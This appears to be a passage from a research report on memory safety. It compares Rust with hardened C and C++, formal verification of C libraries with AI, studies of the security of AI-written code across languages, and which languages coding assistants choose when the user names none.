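The first two patterns were familiar. In 2021, according to Georgia Tech, Bae and other researchers used the tool Rudra to scan 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library. Bae concludes that the familiar mistakes are still difficult to avoid, that AI tools have brought the third pattern within reach, and that Rust's high standard is worth keeping. FORGE's search helps test whether Rust looks safe only because few people have looked for bugs. The AI system found several real errors, which shows that Rust code is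 not free of them, but the rate is far below that of C.

Engineers are also trying to prove that Rust's standard library is safe. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) describes a public contest that the foundation and Amazon's cloud division launched in November 2024. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, one of the engineers' tools, Kani, can't detect violations of Rust's rules on when two pointers may refer to the same memory. It also can't detect data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordinating.

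Even a program with no unsafe code depends on the compiler to reject bad programs. In October 2026, someone reported an 11-year-old flaw that could let Rust's compiler accept code that stores a short-lived reference where only a long-lived one belongs, so that the program later reads freed memory. Owen (2026) notes in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that the Rust project considers the flaw high priority but thinks only deliberately malicious code could exploit it.

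Two months later, Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), a study of four ways to find bugs with language models. According to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026), Anthropic asked Claude in one test to prove that safe Rust's guarantees hold, and Claude produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads freed memory because of a compiler bug more than seven years old. Bugs like these matter most to anyone who runs Rust code from strangers and relies on the compiler to keep it harmless. A programmer writing a parser is much less likely to hit one, since both bugs survived for years in a compiler that many people use every day.

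Connecting Rust to C is a more ordinary danger. Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs step by step and checks for broken memory rules, can't check the C functions they call. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* combined Miri with a second tool that can run those functions, and found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 libraries. Three of the cases were in libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day. A Rust parser inside the 300,000-line C codebase would also connect to C, so the team should expect a smaller benefit there than in a new program written entirely in Rust.

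Garbage-collected languages have a similar weak point. The standard Python interpreter is written in C, and the main Java virtual machine is largely C++. A memory error in either can expose a program whose own code is safe. But thousands of organizations use these runtimes and experts examine them constantly, while a C parser that one company wrote for itself gets none of that attention.

### Flaws that remain after the switch

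If 20 memory errors make up 70% of a component's vulnerabilities, the component has about 29 vulnerabilities in total. A language that prevented every memory error would leave about 9.

The Rust consultancy corrode describes a common bug from an audit of Rust versions of basic Linux commands. A program checks whether a file is safe to use, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker who can write to the folder replaces the file with a link to something sensitive, which the program changes or deletes with its own privileges. Rust's standard library makes this mistake easy because its most convenient functions look up a file by name on every call. Bugs of this kind were the largest group in the audit, and they are why Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the older C versions of the commands that copy, move and delete files.

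People have had decades to find and fix mistakes in old C programs. Rewriting one in Rust removes most memory errors at once but can bring back other errors fixed long ago in the original, so the net benefit can be small or even negative at first. New components don't carry this risk because they have no earlier fixes to lose.

### Making C and C++ safer instead

A team that can't change language, or doesn't want to, can reduce memory errors in several other ways. These differ a lot in which errors they catch and how many resources they require.

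The least demanding option is a C++ standard library that checks bounds. In November 2024, Google reported that it had turned on such checks across its servers, slowing performance by an average of 0.3%. Crashes from invalid memory access fell by about 30%, and the checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs. They are well worth adding to existing C++, but they miss the parser's `memcpy`, as C++26's checks do, and they don't prevent uses after free. Google's results also can't be converted into vulnerabilities per million lines, so they can't be compared directly with Android's figures of 0.2 and 1,000.

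Plain C needs more help, because a C pointer carries no record of how much memory it may reach. Apple has developed an extension to the Clang compiler that lets programmers supply the missing information:

```c
void parse(const uint8_t *__counted_by(received) packet,
           size_t received);
```

The note `__counted_by(received)` gives the compiler the length of `packet`, which is the number of bytes that arrived. If a message has a stated length of 200 bytes but contains 10, the program stops before the copy. The compiler already has the size of `body`, so it can also stop the 5,000-byte message. Apple's engineers measured an average slowdown of around 5% on small benchmark programs. The protection covers only bounds, so it doesn't catch the forgotten timer, and programmers have to write the notes.

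AI can do much of that writing. Mohammed and colleagues built a tool called MSA for Checked C, a version of C with similar notes. It breaks a program into pieces small enough for a language model and supplies the context needed for each. On real programs of up to 20,000 lines, the size of the component in the example, MSA inferred 86% of the notes that the best conventional tools could not. A wrong note can't make the program unsafe, because the Checked C compiler enforces safety whether or not the notes are right. The same division of labour attracts Matsakis to Rust. Unlike a Rust translation, using Checked C leaves the team with code that C programmers can still read. The research used models from before 2026, and current ones can probably do more.

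Fil-C, a compiler by the programmer Filip Pizlo, goes further. It compiles ordinary C and C++ and attaches hidden information to every pointer about the memory it may use. Together with a garbage collector, this stops overflows and uses after free. Most programs need few changes, but a team must also recompile every C library the program uses. In 2025, Pizlo put the slowdown at about 1.5 times in good cases and 4 times in bad ones, and Fil-C ran only on Linux with 64-bit x86 processors. These limits could be acceptable for a parser on an ordinary server, but people who choose C for speed would lose their reason for choosing it.

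CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, puts similar checks in the processor. Each pointer includes its own limits, and the hardware blocks any access outside them. Microsoft's security researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety issues reported to the company in 2019. In a 2021 study of about 6 million lines of desktop software, engineers had to change only 0.026% of the lines to adapt it to CHERI. But a CHERI program needs a CHERI processor, and almost nobody owns one. CHERI may suit devices whose maker controls the hardware, such as the pump, better than software that must run on customers' existing machines.

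| Approach | Message claiming 5,000 bytes | Forgotten timer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Program stops | Compiler rejects the code | New language; boundary with existing C |
| Hardened C++ library | Stops only if the code uses the library's types | Not caught | About 0.3% in Google's servers |
| Bounds notes in C | Program stops | Not caught | Writing the notes; around 5% slower in benchmarks |
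| Fil-C | Program stops | Program stops | 1.5 to 4 times slower; few platforms |
| CHERI | Processor stops the program | Caught with added software that tracks freed memory | New processors |

Fil-C and CHERI both track the size of a buffer, but not how much of it the latest message filled. Suppose the program receives every message into the same 2,048-byte buffer. If a message claims 200 bytes but carries 10, copying 200 bytes stays within the buffer, so both would allow the copy, and the parser could leak 190 bytes of an earlier message. The C note above avoids this because it names the number of bytes received. Rust avoids it if the programmer passes the parser only the part of the buffer that the message filled, which is the usual practice, but the compiler can't enforce it.

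Many defences are also unavailable where C is most common. Vander Stoep points out that many don't work in firmware, which combines high privileges with tight limits on performance. A small chip may have no guard pages or address randomization. An assistant should therefore find out what the device supports before treating hardening as a substitute for Rust. This complicates all three positions, because firmware teams are also the most likely to have a sound reason for using C.

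### Proving that C code cannot crash

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has some property for every input in a given range. It used to take experts years, which ruled it out for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem.

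The team started from existing fuzz tests, which call a library with huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test became a mathematical statement that no input up to 64 megabytes can make the program crash. Claude then had to prove the statement for the compiled program, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The proofs come to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but a proof checker verifies them, so no human has to read them. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). While trying to complete the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

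A proof that the C parser can't crash would be a stronger guarantee than a switch to Rust. Rust would prevent the overflow, but a hostile message could still cause an outage. The proof would rule out both, and the team could keep its C code, reviewers and certified compiler.

The guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 particular ways of calling the 123 libraries, in a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. A program that calls a library in any other way gets no guarantee. The proofs also exclude programs that do several things at once and libraries that are loaded only when a program starts. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run this software on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, with glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

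Other researchers are closing that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete x86 program that uses glibc. The team believes it is the first such proof to be published, and began the work only in mid-September. Verification is much harder on real computers. On the processor the team chose, glibc's function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the simple RISC-V version has 14 and 4. The proof also assumes one specific processor and a program that does one thing at a time.

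A proof applies to one exact version of a compiled program. After each change, somebody has to run the prover again and deal with any part that fails. The Rust compiler's checks are more limited, but they take only seconds or minutes each time. For now, proof looks most valuable for mature C libraries that change slowly and have millions of users. New code that changes every day is still better off in a language that prevents the errors from the start. If proving becomes a routine step for agents before they hand over their work, the security argument for steering new projects away from C will be much weaker.

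AI also makes it possible to combine the two methods. In the same project, according to OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a proof that it follows Python's rules. The interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the remaining cases were known exceptions. A full version could eventually replace the C code that Python programs run on.

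### A comparison that would settle the size of the benefit

Android's figures compare code of different ages that did different jobs. A decisive test would compare code written to do the same jobs. Researchers could write detailed specifications for, say, 150 components of about 20,000 lines each, including network parsers, image decoders and small drivers. Developers using current coding agents would build each component three times, once in ordinary C, once in C or C++ with the best available hardening, and once in Rust. The researchers would randomly assign developers to versions.

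Separate teams would then search all the versions for vulnerabilities, using the same AI tools and budget for each. The organizers could plant known errors in some of the code to estimate how many the searchers miss. If the searchers found only half of the planted errors, the real totals would be about twice the reported ones. The searchers should count flaws of every kind, so that a version with fewer memory errors but more logic errors would not look better than it is. A second search after a year of maintenance would show whether the C versions had stayed as safe as they were at the start.

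A test of this size could distinguish between the possibilities in the earlier table. If a complete search found no memory vulnerability in 300,000 lines of Rust, which is 15 components, the researchers could be 95% confident that the density was below 10 per million lines. To show that it was below 1 per million, they would need 3 million lines, which is all 150 components. Until recently, writing that much software three times would have been prohibitively expensive, but agents have made it plausible. The most useful result would be the difference in vulnerabilities between Rust and hardened C. If the difference were ten per component, an assistant that silently wrote C would be doing real damage, but if it were a tenth of one, the user's reasons for choosing C would usually matter more.

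## How well and how securely assistants write code in different languages

People wrote most of the code behind Android's figures. Rust's advantage could be smaller when an AI model writes the code, either because the model makes fewer memory errors in C or because it writes poor Rust. Researchers have tested the security of AI-written code since 2021 but have rarely set out to compare languages.

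### Early experiments with Copilot and Codex

The first large test, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), covered GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The researchers wrote short unfinished programs in which a careless completion would introduce a known weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. In the main part of the study, 258 of 513 C programs were vulnerable (50.3%), compared with 219 of 571 Python programs (38.4%). One faulty C completion wrote a random number as text into a 32-byte buffer, although the text can need 48 bytes.

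This difference is weak evidence about memory safety, because the tasks differed between the two languages and Python has no buffer overflows to test for. Within C, Copilot did better on memory safety than on other kinds of flaws. Of the 243 C programs tested for buffer errors and uses after free, 85 (35%) were vulnerable, which is below the overall rate for Python. When the C program had to run a system command that included text from a user, 40 of 43 completions were vulnerable, compared with 15 of 23 for a similar task in Python. Copilot also rarely checked whether a request for memory had succeeded before using the result. Safe Rust prevents that mistake too, though the mistake usually causes a crash rather than letting an attacker take over.

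Pearce and colleagues tested suggestions that no human had reviewed. Two experiments in 2022 examined what people did with assistants' suggestions, and their results seemed to conflict.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 others no assistant. Everyone had up to two hours for a set of small security-related tasks, five of which the researchers analysed. When asked to write code for signing a message, 3% of the people with the assistant wrote secure code, compared with 21% of those without it. For a function that should open files from one folder only, 12% of those with the assistant and 29% of those without it wrote secure code. Yet people with the assistant were more likely than the others to believe their code was secure. In the folder task, assistant users who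 wrote insecure code rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, while those who wrote secure code rated it at 1.5.

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C over two weeks. The program stored the items in a linked list, in which each record holds the address of the next. Half of the students received suggestions from Codex. Three researchers read all the code together and marked the security bugs. On average, the students with suggestions had slightly fewer severe bugs per line of code but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09).

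Sandoval and colleagues' test indicated that any increase in severe bugs per line was smaller than 10%, the largest increase they were prepared to tolerate. People sometimes misquote this result. For example, *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes it as 10% more security bugs.

The two experiments got different results mainly because their tasks differed. Perry and colleagues found harm in Python and JavaScript tasks that depended on knowing a particular fact, such as which source of random numbers is safe for a signature. Codex often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people using it may have searched the web less. In the C task that Sandoval and colleagues set, the difficulty was keeping track of pointers and buffer sizes. Students without Codex already averaged about two severe bugs per function, so its suggestions had little room to make things worse. Perry and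 colleagues' one C task, formatting a number with commas, also showed no large difference in security, but Codex often answered it in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. Sandoval and colleagues also used a weaker version of Codex and gave people much more time.

In the shopping-list study, Codex's suggestions did spread one memory error. When adding an item, a student's program should have copied the item's name. Many programs stored only the name's address, which would cause a use after free if the caller later freed the name. Rust's compiler would have rejected this mistake. It usually appeared first in a suggestion from Codex, and the students who accepted it most often had the most copies of it at the end.

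### Testing whether code works and is secure

Early studies often didn't check whether the code worked, so a program that did nothing could pass as secure. Newer benchmarks run each program on ordinary inputs and then on hostile ones. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing complete web back ends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 software frameworks. Of the 11 models it tested in early 2025, even the best rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against around half of the applications that worked.

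Agents have done worse on real projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 combinations of agent and model on 186 feature requests from open-source projects. One agent, using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions to 57% of the requests but secure solutions to only 11.8%. Agents probably do better on ordinary work, because the researchers chose requests for which a human programmer had written vulnerable code.

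Both benchmarks mostly used models that are now more than a year old. Santos de Moura and colleagues provide the best view of progress since then. They tested 32 models released between February 2024 and August 2026 on the 119 short tasks of *CWEval* (2025). In each task, a model completes a single function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Each model tried every task 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs.

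They report two measures. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 programs work, and 60 of those also withstand the attack:

- The **functionality-security gap** is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. Here it is (80 − 60) / 100 = 0.20.
- The **conditional vulnerability rate** is the share of *working* programs that are insecure. Here it is (80 − 60) / 80 = 0.25.

By the first measure, the gap for OpenAI's main models narrowed from 0.30 for GPT-4o to about 0.10 for GPT-5, then widened to 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 0.28, hardly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro two years earlier. Gemini's code still improved, because the share of its programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much. All seven model families, five of them with openly available weights, wrote more secure code in their newest version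 than in their first. An earlier study by Cannavale and others used the same tasks and found that the gap had narrowed for Claude but not for Meta's Llama.

A new version of a model can also write less secure code than the one before it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, did worse than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that models handled worst. Cheaper models wrote less secure code than the main model of the same generation in eight of the nine comparisons with a significant difference. A developer who wants secure code should therefore check the model as well as the language.

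*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* mentions a 2023 repeat of part of the Copilot study, in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Trials with people have been less common since 2022. In one, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 159 freelance developers wrote a login system and a list of websites for each user, using the free version of Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Code from the paid version was not significantly more secure than code from the free one.

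Research on real projects suggests that memory errors aren't the main problem in most AI-written code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that agents had proposed to software projects. The recurring flaws were ones that a memory-safe language doesn't prevent: slow text-matching patterns, injection, and path traversal, in which an attacker's input makes a program open a file outside the intended folder. Project maintainers accepted many of the flawed changes.

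### Why C comes out worst

C code had the highest vulnerability rate for 27 of the 32 models. On average, Go had the second-highest rate, followed by C++, while JavaScript and Python had the lowest. Go is memory-safe and C++ isn't, so memory safety can't explain this ranking. For every model, the C tasks that tested only memory safety had the lowest vulnerability rate of any group. C's high rate came from other weaknesses, and it was still the highest when the researchers compared only the 15 types of weakness tested in all five languages.

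The cause seems to be that some languages' libraries make secure code easier to write. For example, a web page that displays a user's name needs to neutralize any code hidden in the name. Python and Go do this with one library call, but in C the model has to write the function itself. Every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for this kind of task was vulnerable, while its vulnerability rate in Go and Python was close to zero.

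Another task is to write code that checks a signed token, which a website might use to recognize a logged-in user. The code should accept only tokens signed with the method the website uses. Among working programs, 73% were insecure in Go, 71% in C and only 4% in Python. The Python rate is low because the Python library does not decode a token until the programmer names the permitted method.

Python programs were often vulnerable where the library had an unsafe option. When a task involved loading YAML data, the prompt imported a loader that can run code hidden in the data. About 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable, because most of them used that loader. The usual JavaScript library is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs had the flaw. The models tended to use whichever option the language or the prompt made easiest.

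This supports the argument for safe defaults, but safe memory handling is only one of many. An assistant that chose Go over C++ to secure a login system could make the system less secure.

Some flaws were almost universal. For example, nearly all models failed to remove line breaks from logged text in any of the five languages. If the network parser writes each device's name to a log, an attacker can put a line break in the name and add a false entry after it. The benchmark doesn't include Rust, but Rust's compiler wouldn't catch this mistake, since the text is valid and the memory access is legal.

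Differences between languages may also shrink. OpenAI's models improved most in C, and its newest models showed the smallest differences of any current family. But Google's models and several of the open ones improved less in C than in other languages, so C fell further behind. Cannavale and others concluded from their study that language wasn't a major factor, but they gave each language a single score that averaged all weaknesses together, which can hide large differences on individual ones.

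### Memory errors in AI-written C

Steering toward Rust prevents few memory errors if models seldom make them in C. There is some evidence that models now make fewer than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human and AI code in Python, Java and C. In Python and Java, the human code had the fewest security problems. In C, about 9% of the human-written samples were vulnerable, with an average of 2.32 problems in each vulnerable function, more than for any of the AI models. A few memory-safety patterns accounted for most of the findings in C, and the models produced fewer of them, but their C code wasn't safer overall.

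Other methods give much higher figures. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study by Tihanyi and others, which used mathematical verification on 331,000 C programs written by nine older models and found at least 62% vulnerable. Part of the difference comes from what each study counts as a vulnerability, so neither figure can be compared with Android's 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) says earlier research paid too little attention to C and C++.

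The low rate on memory tasks in Santos de Moura's study is encouraging, but these tasks were probably easier than real C programming because the model saw the whole problem at once and wrote one function. In the network parser, the code that frees a device's record and the timer that later uses that record could be thousands of lines apart, and different agents might have written them in different months. Progress on memory safety also hasn't been steady. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never read outside a buffer in their working programs for the relevant tasks, but OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. This comparison covers very few tasks, so it may not apply to C code in general.

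If a model's C had a quarter as many memory vulnerabilities per line as Android's older code, the 20,000-line component from the previous section would contain 5 instead of 20. Rust could then prevent at most 5, which is still a large benefit for software that attackers can reach over a network. If the model's C had a hundredth as many, Rust would prevent one vulnerability in every five such components.

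### How models write Rust

No one seems to have published a study in which the same models write the same programs in C and in Rust and researchers then attack both. The closest evidence is from researchers who measured how often models use unsafe code when translating programs into Rust. If a model used `unsafe` whenever the compiler rejected its code, its Rust would have many of C's problems.

In one experiment, a language model translating C programs into Rust almost never used `unsafe` blocks. The model was part of *AdaTrans* (2026), a system that repairs the model's mistakes over several rounds and solved 81% of its tasks on average. In each of three runs, one of the successfully tested programs (1.19%) contained an `unsafe` block. Less than 0.1% of all lines were inside such blocks. A model that received no help with repairs had a similar rate (1.05% of programs). By contrast, c2rust,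 a conventional translator that closely follows the structure of the C code, put almost 98% of its lines inside `unsafe` blocks.

If each unsafe line is as dangerous as a line of C, as the earlier pessimistic estimate assumed, the 20,000-line component would have 0.02 memory vulnerabilities at 0.1% unsafe code and 0.8 at Android's 4%. An operating system needs much more unsafe code than small standalone programs do, so this difference doesn't show that models write safer Rust than Android's engineers. A model may also make more mistakes than an expert inside each `unsafe` block, which a count of blocks can't show.

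This result fits Matsakis's argument that the compiler keeps agents on track. When a translation broke Rust's memory rules, AdaTrans gave the model examples of how to reorganize ownership within safe Rust. A user can also add a one-line setting that makes the compiler reject any `unsafe` block in the project's own code, though the project's libraries could still contain unsafe code.

### What a safer language costs the assistant

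Models are trained on much less Rust than Python. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, contains around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java but only 12 of Rust. If this made models much worse at Rust, assistants that chose it by default for memory safety would waste users' money or produce programs that didn't work.

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) measured the cost of having five models, each working as an agent, solve 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. OCaml is a memory-safe language with a strict compiler and even less public code than Rust. The agents could see all the tests and had up to 40 turns and 10 minutes for each problem.

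The table gives cost in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates and its provider charges for. The last column compares Rust with Python on the same problem.

| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in Java | Solved in Rust | Solved in OCaml | Token cost of Rust relative to Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 1.36 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 1.16 times |
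| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 1.57 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84% | 79% | 84% | 77% | 1.20 times |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 82% | 86% | 62% | 1.07 times (not significant) |

The models used up to 57% more tokens in Rust than in Python but solved about as many problems. Rust often took only slightly longer. GPT-5.5 took a median of 19 seconds in Rust and 18 in Python, but GLM-5.2 took 29 in Rust and 13 in Python. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about as many tokens in Java as in Rust, so someone who needs memory safety but not Rust's speed wouldn't save many tokens by choosing Java.

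The agents' working methods explain some of the difference. In OCaml, the smaller models often submitted programs that didn't compile, then tried nearly the same thing again. Gemma did this most often. In its failed OCaml attempts, 92% of the errors came from the compiler and 8% from wrong answers. On one problem it failed 14 times in a row and spent the second half of those attempts alternating between two programs it had already tried. Once it identified the error, its original method passed every test.

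The models repeated failed attempts far less often in Rust than in OCaml. Gemma did so at least once on 15% of problems in Rust and 15% in Python, compared with 71% in OCaml. For Qwen, the figures were 12% in Rust, 8% in Python and 60% in OCaml. A strict compiler evidently doesn't have to slow an agent down much. The model's familiarity with the language seems to matter more, although the study wasn't designed to separate the two effects.

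Agents also worked out solutions in Python before writing them in the requested language. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems. Agents sometimes used Python only for a quick calculation, but sometimes they did most of the work in it. On one hard problem, GLM-5.2 spent 11 turns testing its ideas in Python, then wrote a Rust program that worked the first time. This is mostly harmless for the user, since the finished program contains only Rust, though they pay for the extra tokens.

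Wu and colleagues didn't test C or C++, so their results don't show whether Rust would take more tokens than the languages it would usually replace. C might take fewer because it is more familiar, or more because the agent has to find memory errors by running the program. The contest problems were also short and self-contained. Rust's ownership rules cause more difficulty when many parts of a large program share data, as with the device records and timers in the parser, so Rust could require more tokens in a real project. For a small new parser, however, even 57% more tokens would cost little compared with the time people spend reviewing it.

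### Asking for secure code

A user who wants to keep C could tell the assistant to write it securely. This takes almost no effort and doesn't require anyone to learn a new language, so if it worked as well as switching to Rust, the case for steering would be weak.

Telling models to write secure code has produced modest gains in published tests. When *CWEval* added such an instruction, Claude 3.5 Haiku improved by 9.8%, the largest gain among the three models tested. GPT-4o mini also improved noticeably, and Llama 3.1 70B less so. The score measured the chance that at least one of ten attempts would both work and be secure, whereas most users accept a single attempt. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones might follow the instruction better. But Zhao and colleagues found in late 2025 that even hints about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem for agents on real projects.

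Neither test measured memory errors separately, so they can't show directly how a security instruction compares with Rust. If the C component starts with 20 memory vulnerabilities and an instruction removes half of them, 10 remain. Rust would leave 2, assuming a 10-fold advantage, the low end of the earlier range. To match that, the instruction would have to remove 90% of the vulnerabilities and keep doing so each time an agent changed the code.

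A general request for security also leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. Putting a safe function where the model will use it may be more effective. In the YAML task, the models mostly used the dangerous loader because the prompt had already imported it, while the one in five programs that called the safe version were all secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend giving models secure functions for this reason. A team that has to write its parser in C could supply a function called `copy_body`, which takes the claimed length, the size of the buffer and the number of bytes received, and prevents the program from copying too much. The easiest way for the assistant to copy the data would then also be safe. This doesn't help with the forgotten timer, which involves no copying.

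One advantage of security instructions over a change of language is that they can cover flaws unrelated to memory. An instruction to remove line breaks from log entries is just as useful in Rust as in C. An assistant still needs security instructions when it writes Rust, though it needs them more when it writes C.

### An experiment that varies only the language

The comparison proposed for Android's figures would use developers working with agents. A separate experiment should leave the developers out, so that only the models' ability in each language affects the result.

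Researchers would write several hundred specifications for programs that process untrusted input, each too large for a single function. Several current models would then write every program under five conditions:

1. C, with no mention of security.
2. C, with detailed security instructions and a set of safe functions.
3. C++, with the compiler's hardening turned on.
4. Go.
5. Rust.

After that, an agent with no memory of the first session would add the same three features to every program, because use-after-free bugs often appear when somebody changes code without knowing what else depends on it. The researchers would discard programs that failed the functional tests but report how many failed, since a language in which models often fail isn't a useful default. They would also record the tokens used and the number of unsafe lines.

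The same AI attackers would then get the same amount of computing time for each program. They would have to demonstrate each flaw with an input that triggers it, so warnings from analysis tools wouldn't count. Memory errors should be counted separately from other flaws, and crashes separately from takeovers, because Rust turns many memory errors into crashes.

If 5% of the programs written in C with security instructions had an exploitable memory error and 0.5% of those in Rust did, the experiment would usually need only about 200 programs in each condition to detect the difference. A smaller difference would take more programs to detect, but it would also give an assistant less reason to question a user's choice of C.

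## Which languages assistants choose, and whether they warn without being asked

The experiment just described would tell each model which language to use, but many users leave that choice to the model. In published tests of that situation, models strongly preferred Python, which is memory-safe, so the preference does little harm to security. For low-level software, however, several of the same models chose C or C++, and none chose Rust.

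### What models write when the user names no language

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. They took six collections of benchmark problems, removed every problem that mentioned a language, and asked each model for three solutions to each remaining problem. Python appeared in the answers to 90% to 97% of the problems, depending on the model.

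Most of those problems are small exercises, for which Python is a sensible choice. The researchers therefore also asked the models for initial code for five projects that Python suits badly: a web server that handles many requests at once, a graphical interface for several operating systems, a trading platform that has to react very fast, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a system-level application. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript was the most common in eight. No model used Rust in any of the 4,000 answers.

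The 58% is a share of combinations, not of programs, so a model that wrote Python in 53 of its 100 answers counts the same as one that wrote it in all 100.

This is mainly a problem of suitability. For example, a trading platform written in Python may be too slow to make money. An assistant that wrote Python for everyone would follow the NSA's advice to use memory-safe languages, but it would frustrate many engineers.

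The system-level application is the exception, and it is the case most relevant to this report. Five of the eight models wrote C or C++ in at least half of their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo used C in 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 50%, while Qwen-2.5-Coder used C every time. The average for C or C++ across all eight models was about 55%. Supporters of steering worry about roughly this default. However, the evidence comes from a single project description, and a different one might have produced other results.

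The models tended to choose established libraries as well as established languages. On Python tasks, they used the data library pandas in 58% of cases and never used Polars, a newer alternative written in Rust. Memory-safe replacements for old C libraries are usually newer than the originals, so the same tendency would make a model less likely to choose them.

### Advice that doesn't match the code

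Twist and colleagues also asked the same models to rank the best languages for each of the five projects. Only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language the model mostly used for that project. The models didn't rank Python highly for these projects, and some left it off the list, but in most cases they still wrote Python.

A user who asks "which language should I use?" can therefore get a different answer from one who just asks for the program. The researchers made the two requests in separate sessions, so the result doesn't show that a model will recommend one language and then use another in the same conversation. A user could ask for the recommendation first and then tell the model to follow it. A company that wants its assistant to prefer memory-safe languages has to count which languages the model writes in, as well as check which ones it recommends.

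Such a count also needs the right scoring. A larger public test set now covers 28 projects in seven areas where Python is a poor default, from phone apps to firmware. It lists the languages that suit each project best, which for firmware are C, C++ and Rust, so a model could get a perfect score on the firmware projects without writing any Rust. A good result would show that a model had stopped overusing Python, but the model might have switched to C.

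All eight models in the earlier study date from 2024 or before, and stronger ones may choose differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably the most capable of the eight, used Python least often on the benchmark problems. For the trading platform, it used Java in 63% of its answers, C++ in 30% and Python in 7%, whereas GPT-4o mini used only Python. If better models choose languages that better fit a project's needs, they will write less Python for fast and low-level programs. The effect on software safety depends on whether they switch to Rust and Go or to C++.

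Rust's larger share of newer agent-assisted projects may be a sign of change. Twist and colleagues also mention early evidence that agents working in established projects use a wider range of libraries, but they doubt that the models' preferences will change much unless companies train and evaluate the models differently.

### Where the preference for Python comes from

The abundance of Python in the public code that models learn from can only partly explain their preference for it. Python had the most contributors of any language on GitHub for the first time in 2024, but it still made up far less than nine-tenths of the code there. Twist and colleagues suspect that companies favour Python when they select training data, or reward it in later training.

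The coding tests companies use to compare models may add to this, since many of the best-known ones are in Python. *Multi-LCB*, which converts one of these tests into other languages, reports signs of overfitting to Python among 20 models, meaning that they had become better at Python tests than at programming in general.

If training produced the preference, training can change it, which is useful to supporters of steering.

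### Whether assistants make popular languages more popular

Models learn partly from code that users of earlier models published. If models also work better in popular languages, those languages can become even more popular. Sociologists call this rich-get-richer pattern the Matthew effect.

In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Gu, Liang and colleagues tested whether AI models perform better in more popular programming languages. They gave five models 3,011 problems from the practice site LeetCode in each of nine languages and submitted each program once, without repairs. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 80% of the problems in Python but 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, which few people use.

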